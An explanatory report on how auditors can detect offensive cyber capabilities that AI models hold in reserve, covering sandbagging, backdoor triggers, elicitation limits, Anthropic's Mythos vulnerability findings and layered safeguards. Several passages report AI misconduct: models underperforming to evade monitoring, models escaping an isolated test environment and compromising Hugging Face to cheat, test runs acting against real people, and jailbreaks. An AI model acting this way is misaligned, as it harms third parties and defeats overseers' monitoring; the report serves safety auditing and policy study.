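# Tracking AI Systems With Offensive Capabilities Held in Reserve

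## What it means to hold an offensive capability in reserve

Large language models, which are programs trained on text, can hold conversations, write software and, with the right tools, operate computers on their own. Some can now also do serious harm. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-defended simulated company network without human help. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

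A *reserve capability* is an ability to cause harm that a system or its holder could use at will but has not used. The holder is whoever controls the system, whether a company, a state agency, or a person with a downloaded copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Showing the ability in a laboratory does not count as using it. "At will" limits how much further work the ability can need. A model that needs an afternoon of adjustment before it can break into networks has that ability in reserve, but one that needs another year of training does not. Cases in between call for judgement.

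In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, not every impressive skill qualifies, and the danger depends on who has the model. A model that can explain uranium enrichment may help a state that already has centrifuges, but it does far less for someone who has none.

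### Ability, disposition and readiness

An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a system on behalf of others, may need to find out what the system can do, what it tends to do, or how quickly its holder could start using an ability. The answers can differ widely for the same system.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any tools and access. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the tools and access it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its current access to get more tools. For example, a model that is bad at arithmetic but can browse the web might find an online calculator. In the paper's example of a trained model that sits unloaded in cold storage, the model has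 the absolute capability to act as a chatbot but no contextual capabilities.

Disposition, also called propensity, is the tendency to do one thing rather than another. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, usually declined to write harmful content, but users who found the right wording (a "jailbreak") got it to comply. Its thousands of refusals were good evidence of how it tended to behave, but almost no evidence of what it was able to write. Musheno points out that even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous, because it will help a malicious user.

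Readiness is the time and effort it takes to go from deciding to use an ability to using it. It depends on the holder's hardware, staff and permissions at least as much as on the model, so testing the model alone will not measure it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors review any proposal to give a system more tools or wider access. Such a change can make a dormant ability ready to use without changing the model.

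### Five arrangements

The simplest way to hold an ability in reserve is to withhold the system from others. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a report by Axios, described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. Only the developer and those it gives access can run such a model. The developer may also tell partners or officials about the ability, but everyone else has only rumours to go on.

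A public model's offensive ability can be **locked by safeguards** such as refusals, filters or access rules, even if the ability is widely known. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. The developer can remove the safeguards for chosen users, and an outsider can bypass them with a working jailbreak. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and retrain it, so the safeguards protect only to the extent that they withstand retraining.

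An ability may also be **concealed from testers**. A developer could train a model to score badly on certain tests, in which case the developer knows about the ability and can restore the performance. The model could also sandbag, performing worse than it can without anyone having arranged it. Then possibly no human knows about the ability, and it comes into use when the model stops holding back. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, which gives this worry some experimental support.

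Other abilities are **tied to a trigger**. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound software until a request mentions a particular project name, and then insert a security hole. The person who planted the backdoor, or anyone else who knows the trigger, can set it off, while the company running the assistant may not know it exists.

Last, an ability may be **available by changing a setting**. A drone might require its operator's approval for each strike until someone changes a menu option. The manufacturer and the operator both know about the option, and anyone with access to the settings can change it. An inspector who finds the approval step switched on learns only how the drone is set that day. A language model's standing instructions are a similar setting. Sharkey and colleagues note that a model with no offensive cyber skill of its own may acquire some if those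 instructions include the documentation for hacking software.

These arrangements can overlap. A developer might keep one version of a model to itself and release another behind safeguards, and either version could contain a backdoor that the developer has not found.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

This kind of evaluation starts with a particular harm and works back to a task that a model can attempt. The evaluators choose an attacker and an outcome they are worried about, build a test environment, give the model a goal and tools, run it repeatedly, and compare the results with a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems. (A zero-day is a software vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it.) A model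 also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level.

AISI's test shows the procedure at full scale. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the simulated network, Zero Energy, as three separate Windows environments for corporate, management and research work. The models started with a connected computer and no login credentials, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research environment's chief administrator account. AISI had planted no route to it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

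The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' skill, since better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved their performance. But the models might do less well against real companies, because the test network had no human defenders, one of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

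Realistic testing carries its own risks. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given models internet access in an earlier cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the models took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. These precautions are sensible, but they may make the tests slightly less representative of the conditions in which an attacker would work.

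### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

The most important part of evaluating reserve capabilities is *elicitation*, getting a model to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says evaluators should aim to elicit whatever a motivated bad actor could with comparable effort. It recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their abilities, because someone who steals or downloads a model can remove the safeguards. It also acknowledges that elicitation can always be improved, so there is no clear point at which to stop.

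Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability or be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), a safeguard may have blocked it, or the evaluator may have prompted it badly or supplied poor tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an earlier generation of models. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the memory flaws in a standard security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that feeds a model its tools and intermediate results. It exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts, twenty times the original result.

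*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled demonstration. It tested eight "unlearning" methods, meant to remove hazardous knowledge, on a small open-weight model that correctly answered 70 per cent of a set of questions on hazardous biology. The best method overall reduced the score to 26 per cent, close to guessing. Five kinds of attack through the model's inputs could raise it only to 28 per cent, but attacks that altered the model's weights or internal activity raised it to 66 per cent, so most of the knowledge was still there. After another unlearning method, these attacks returned the score to 71 per cent. The most resistant method kept the score to 36 per cent under attack, but it had left the model struggling to write fluently.

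The experiment tested multiple-choice knowledge in a small model, and it is uncertain how far the result carries over to long tasks such as network intrusion. But it reproduces the auditor's problem, because a tester who used only prompts would have recorded the ability as gone.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one way around this difficulty. If evaluators are reliably better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, then their failure to elicit an ability is good evidence that attackers will fail too. This puts a bound on misuse by those attackers, but doesn't establish what the model could do in principle. The condition is hard to meet when the attacker is a well-funded state, or when the weights are public and attackers are on much the same footing as evaluators. The argument also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own and uses abilities no human managed to elicit.

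### What different levels of access allow

How thoroughly an auditor can test a system depends on how much access the holder allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three levels.

An auditor with **black-box access** sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. The developer may also switch off the filters, provide a version without refusal training, or reveal the model's written reasoning. Even then, the auditor can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

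**Grey-box access** also lets the auditor see some of the model's internals and retrain it on their own data. For example, the auditor may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The auditor can also alter those activations, or look for signs of an ability that never appears in the output. Developers object that the same access could help someone copy the model or defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think on-site work and controlled interfaces can contain most of this risk.

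Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. The holder may also refuse access altogether. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that both companies might keep new models from AISI. AISI did publish its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, but evaluators who depend on the holder's consent can examine only what it agrees to show.

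### What logs and incident records leave out

A usage log lists what people asked of a system and what it did in response, and an incident record lists harms, so an ability that nobody has used appears in neither. Auditors often lack the usage log too, because a withheld model's log belongs to its holder and an open-weight model running on private machines may have no central log.

According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to help them cheat. The models had the necessary skills before they used them, but an incident register compiled a month earlier would have had no entry for the attack. Records can still be useful. Musheno cites a timeline according to which models in training had coordinated smaller exploits weeks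 before, and OpenAI had patched the hole and carried on. He recommends audit logs and incident reports partly for this reason. But those early signs were visible because the models had already begun to misbehave.

Ordinary use can also leave much of a system's behavior untested. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. Few customers write in Morse code, so even a very long usage log could have contained no evidence of the problem.

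Developers can replay the openings of past conversations to a new model and watch how it continues. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examines this method and acknowledges that it can find only failures that occur on the sampled conversations. People may also use a more capable model in ways that do not appear in past conversations.

### The arithmetic of clean tests

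Suppose that a harmful behaviour appears in a share *p* of random tests. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

An auditor who has run 10,000 tests and seen nothing can calculate an upper limit on *p*, the true rate per test. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the value of *p* that gives 10,000 clean tests in a row a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^10,000 equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent. Dividing three by the number of tests gives about the same limit.

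A behaviour that occurs in 0.03 per cent of requests would occur about 300,000 times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small-scale tests to forecast behaviour in deployment. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and track how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. This trend let them forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. Very rare failures remain hard to catch by counting. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and bounding the rate at that level would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

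All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which the system will operate. A backdoor breaks the assumption on purpose. Let *t* be the share of tests that contain the trigger and *h* the probability of harm when the trigger is present. If the behaviour never occurs otherwise, then

*p* = *t* × *h*.

Clean tests put a limit on the product *p*, but the auditor wants to know *h*. Someone who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that testers won't use, such as a date after the audit or a long random string. Then *t* and *p* are both zero or very close to it, and the tests come out clean even if *h* is 100 per cent. The limit of 0.03 per cent is still correct for the tests, but it does not apply when the person who knows the trigger sends it.

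Clean test results should reassure an auditor less about a capability held in reserve than about a fault that appears at random. If an auditor starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that a model is harmful, and the suspected fault would appear at random in one test out of a thousand, 10,000 clean tests reduce the suspicion to about one in two million. If the suspected fault is instead a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the tests, the model will pass whether or not it has the backdoor, so the suspicion stays at 1 per cent however many such tests are run.

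Auditors cannot rely on guessing the trigger because, as Che and colleagues point out, there are far more possible strings of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. Sandbagging can create the same problem without a secret phrase. If a model behaves badly only when it does not recognise a test, no number of recognisable tests will reveal that behaviour. In either case, an auditor needs other evidence, from the model's weights and activations or from how its developer trained it.

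## Claude Mythos Preview: undisclosed vulnerabilities and an intelligence agency's access

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and chose not to release to the public. Anthropic openly described the model's hacking ability, but outsiders still had to learn how strong that ability was, how many unpatched software flaws the model had found, and who could use the model or the flaws in the meantime.

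According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The company had no plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

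### What Anthropic measured

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The test omitted the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such an attack, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

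The researchers also searched for zero-days in widely used software. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, starting with the most promising files. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial bugs.

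A thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server, with no human help after the first request. The server accepted up to 400 bytes of data into a space with room for 96, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory. The attack was too long to fit into one message, so the model split it across six and gained complete control of the machine.

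Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so an auditor could not have predicted it from a list of training goals. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. This was one of the main reasons the company restricted access.

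### The AI Security Institute's tests

Those results come from the company that built and sells the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides outside evidence from short hacking puzzles and longer simulated attacks on networks. The main simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave the model network access and explicitly told it to attack.

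Mythos Preview completed the whole 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment. By late May, however, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* was reporting that the model had completed both simulations. The Decoder attributes this result to a newer version.

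Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. An attacker may not need a reliable tool. If each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. Against a real company, however, early failures might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stresses that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

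The AISI tests are good evidence that the model can carry out the steps of an intrusion in sequence, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that the model can find unknown flaws in software that experts have studied for decades. The best support for that claim comes from the people who checked and fixed the flaws.

### How many flaws, and how many fixes

The undisclosed vulnerabilities Anthropic has found are a second offensive reserve, alongside the model. Anyone with a report of an unpatched flaw can try to attack machines running the affected software, even without access to Mythos.

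On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software as of 2 November 2026. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before a human has examined it. The count covers all Claude models, so it does not show how many Mythos Preview found. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, the people who look after each project, and knew of 629 patches.

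Progress since the spring has been slow. The May figures below come from Techzine and from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a security mailing list message that quoted the dashboard at the time.

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
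| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The confirmation rate applies only to findings that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first. The rate also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without the same independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, of the first 34, he judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and had confirmed six as low-severity. One project is a small sample, but its results are a reason not to apply the 94 per cent confirmation rate to all 37,966 candidates.

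The same article reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public list of findings. The dashboard's figure is 629, and neither Garrity nor Anthropic has reconciled the two. Even the higher number is less than 2 per cent of the candidates, and a patch protects only those who install it.

The backlog also means that Anthropic and its contractors know about real flaws that the software's maintainers may not. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, 1,862 had reached maintainers through the reviewing firms. As many as 4,147 may have been waiting, though some are duplicates and maintainers may have learned of others by another route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them faster, and nothing in the dashboard figures suggests that it is keeping them to use in attacks.

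### Committing to a secret report

Anthropic cannot publish details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so outsiders would normally have to take its word that the flaw exists. Anthropic addresses this partly with *cryptographic commitments*, which use a hash function to turn a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

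Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a mail server on 1 June. She writes a report, *R*: "Version 4.2 crashes when it receives an address longer than 400 characters." She then generates a long random value, *r*, joins it to the report, and calculates

*C* = hash(*R* followed by *r*).

She publishes *C* that day and keeps *R* and *r* secret. On 1 September, after the maintainers have released a patch, she publishes *R* and *r*. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the result matches *C*, she had the report by 1 June. She could not have written a different report later to fit *C*, because finding two files with the same hash is also impractical with a sound hash function.

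The random value *r* stops people from guessing the report's contents. Without it, an attacker who suspected that the report concerned one of 1,000 programs could think of 10,000 likely descriptions for each and hash all 10 million possible reports in seconds on an ordinary computer. If *r* is 128 bits long, the attacker would also have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 random values for each description.

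Anthropic's pages show that it uses this method. In April, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of specific reports and exploits, and promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of notifying the affected party. Anthropic has since kept a longer ledger of hashes. *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each one, including the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the demonstration attack. The list doesn't include a random value, but the long description makes guessing much harder than in the mail-server example, since an attacker would need to reproduce the whole document exactly.

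### What the hashes can prove

A matching hash proves possession by the date the hash became public. Each entry's "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was computed or published. An auditor who needs firm evidence of timing should rely on a copy of the page saved by a third party.

Until Anthropic opens an entry, outsiders also can't judge the quality of the finding from its hash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden files "could be empty". A company could exaggerate its abilities by publishing thousands of hashes of worthless files, and outsiders wouldn't find out until the files were due to be opened. Anthropic may never open some entries. If it withdraws a finding or marks it as a duplicate before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals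 among the ledger's 7,349 entries.

A list of hashes can't show that it is complete. Suppose the researcher has ten reports, publishes hashes of eight and sells the other two to an intelligence agency. When she later reveals the eight, every hash matches. Her published record would look the same if she had started with eight reports or with 80, so an auditor can't use the matches to estimate how many flaws she has kept back.

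The ledger has a similar gap by design, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most of the 37,966 candidates have no entry, and many may turn out to be false. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing members or government agencies find on their own with the model. To check that every confirmed flaw has an entry, an auditor would need the records of the scans, including the model's outputs and the outside firms' verdicts. This check would still miss any search run outside the recorded system.

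### The National Security Agency's access

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, breaks into foreign networks as part of its work. In mid-2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to TechSpot's summary of the story, *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and adapt the model to particular tasks.

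The newspaper's claims about offensive use come from unnamed sources. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for infiltrating networks in countries such as China and Iran, but the report left open whether the NSA had used it in a live operation and whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with any such operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic did not comment. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* and reports from several other outlets repeated the claim, but they relied on the same article, so they don't independently confirm it.

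The evidence that the government used the model at all is firmer. In February the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, Judge Rita Lin cited the government's use of Mythos in her 27 August ruling as a reason to doubt that the government's security concerns about the company were sincere. Her ruling does not establish that anyone used the model for hacking.

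The agency's access was unstable. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Between those dates, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency had lost the newer model. Three days later, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic was restoring access for selected organisations.

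The Defense Department won a separate court case on 25 September, when an appeals court upheld its power to exclude Anthropic's models. In October a spokesperson told the trade publication MeriTalk that the department had stopped using the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Read literally, the statement covers the NSA. But it does not name the agency, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* had described the NSA's supply as exempt from the department's earlier ban. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the NSA still has access.

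An agency could still use the flaws it had already found with the model after losing access, until someone else discovered and patched them.

### How governments decide which flaws to keep

A government that finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, whose patch protects everyone who installs it, or keep it secret for espionage and attack. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

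A US agency must submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known to an NSA-run secretariat. The secretariat notifies the other participating agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest. A board then decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. Its members come from the CIA and from departments including Homeland Security, Commerce, State and Defense. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether the maker can fix the flaw, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement. An agency that disagrees can take the dispute to the National Security Council. If the government keeps a flaw, the board must reconsider it every year.

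The charter has exceptions, such as agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers that may prevent disclosure. The process also applies only to the government, so Anthropic can decide when to report a flaw, subject to its own policy. An NSA analyst who found the same flaw with Mythos would have to submit it to the process unless an exception applied.

Few people can inspect the decisions. The participating agencies see the individual cases, and congressional intelligence committees receive a classified annual report. The government's first unclassified figures, reported by the journalist Kim Zetter in 2025, showed 39 disclosures in 2023, ten of which concerned flaws it had kept after reviews in earlier years. The figures did not include the number of flaws the government was still keeping. As with Anthropic's ledger, outsiders can count the disclosed flaws but cannot work out how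 many are still held.

The process may also struggle with the number of candidate flaws that AI tools produce. Anthropic's candidates averaged about 730 a week over the year to November. Many would not qualify for review, but the board normally meets once a month, and its members have to weigh each case. If agencies find flaws at a similar rate, they will need either many more reviewers or rules for deciding cases in bulk.

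China's rules give the state earlier notice of vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, which will often be before a patch is ready. Researchers generally may not publish the details before the company has a fix, or pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose staff had found a severe flaw in the logging software Log4j and told the software's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

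The regulation orders companies to fix their products and does not openly authorize the state to keep flaws for use in attacks, but it gives officials early knowledge of them. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how reports to the industry ministry can reach bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The regulation contains no process like the American board's for weighing disclosure against retention, and it gives outsiders no way to review what officials do with the reports. It could also affect Anthropic's findings, because a Chinese company that receives a flaw report from Anthropic must tell the industry ministry within two days.

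State-linked hackers use software flaws that the makers don't know about. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that exploited a flaw in VMware's server-management software from at least early September, more than two months before a patch was available. Google's researchers discovered the campaign, but it isn't known how the group learned of the flaw, so the case is not evidence that the group learned of it through the reporting rules.

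### How long a secret flaw lasts

The argument for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on whether someone else will find it. In 2017, RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws they used each year. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used other data and put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent. If an agency held 100 secret flaws, these estimates imply that others would find about six to 20 of them within a year.

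Both estimates predate models like Mythos, and there are signs that the rate has risen. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the team behind OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, as having seen several cases of a researcher independently finding a bug that AI tools had already identified. VulnCheck noticed entries in Anthropic's ledger whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one case, another company had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

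This evidence is anecdotal, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. Rival models trained on similar material and pointed at the same code are likely to find some of the same mistakes. If so, a secret flaw loses its value sooner, and keeping it secret exposes the public to more people who know about it. That strengthens the case for disclosure, but it could also encourage an agency to use the flaws it holds before they lose their value.

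### The case for restricted access, and the case against

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos is that defenders need a head start. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs until it crashes. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers became a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expect the same of language models in the long run, but they think attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

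Some defenders have used their early access well. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla has paid staff who can write and release patches, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Early access helps them much less unless somebody also pays for the repairs. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which addresses this problem more directly than wider access to the model would.

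Releasing a patch carries a risk, because attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws in Linux. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks in more than half of its attempts. In November, Help Net Security reported that Google had found at least one criminal or state operation in which AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. A patch may therefore leave users who are slow to install it temporarily worse off.

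The objection to restricted access is that it concentrates offensive power. A single American company chose who received the model first. It also holds the unreported flaws, and it reportedly sent engineers to help an intelligence agency use the model. Foreign governments and companies had to worry that Anthropic would leave them out or that Washington would block their access. The June export controls showed that the second worry was justified. Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* reports the reply of an unnamed source close to Anthropic, who argued that the United States needs offensive abilities to strengthen its defences because its adversaries may be building similar tools. Chinese or Iranian officials could use the same argument to justify their own offensive tools.

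Releasing the model to everyone would reduce Anthropic's control, but it would also give it to criminals before most of the known flaws had patches. Anthropic has instead widened access in stages. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in mid-2026, and in October it moved Glasswing members into a programme for security professionals that has three levels of access and also covers its later models. More defenders now have the tools, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

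The model's exclusivity may be short-lived, since Semafor puts the best openly available models less than a year behind the leaders. But an organisation with access to Mythos in the meantime could have used it to collect undisclosed vulnerabilities. Even if others learned of 20 per cent of them each year, about half would still be secret after three years.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually run projects like Glasswing. To answer the objection, such a body would need a say in who can use the model, along with access to the scan records and the list of unreported flaws. It would also need a way to examine how intelligence agencies use the model, which governments have so far kept to themselves.

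## GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1: public models with restricted offensive functions

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but it has since sold models of the same class by releasing each one in two forms. On 1 September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for customers it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them.

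Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, using the same name for the public and restricted versions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version handles defensive tasks, such as checking code for security, but will not create exploits. OpenAI had by then rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions at first. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

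The same weights can serve a student debugging homework and a professional penetration tester. The developer can grant or revoke a customer's access to the offensive functions without retraining the model. An auditor already knows that the offensive ability exists, but still has to find out how strong it is, how well the safeguards work, and which customers the developer has exempted from them.

### Refusals, classifiers and vetting

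Both developers use several layers of protection, so a request that gets past one may still fail at the next. The innermost layer is training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's stricter limits for higher-risk accounts also work partly through training and cover more of the tasks that could serve either attack or defence.

Classifiers form the next layer. On every request to Fable 5.1, a detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations and flags traffic related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine which are blocked. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the blocked requests instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same handover for the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also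 uses classifiers and later looks for abuse that the live checks may have missed.

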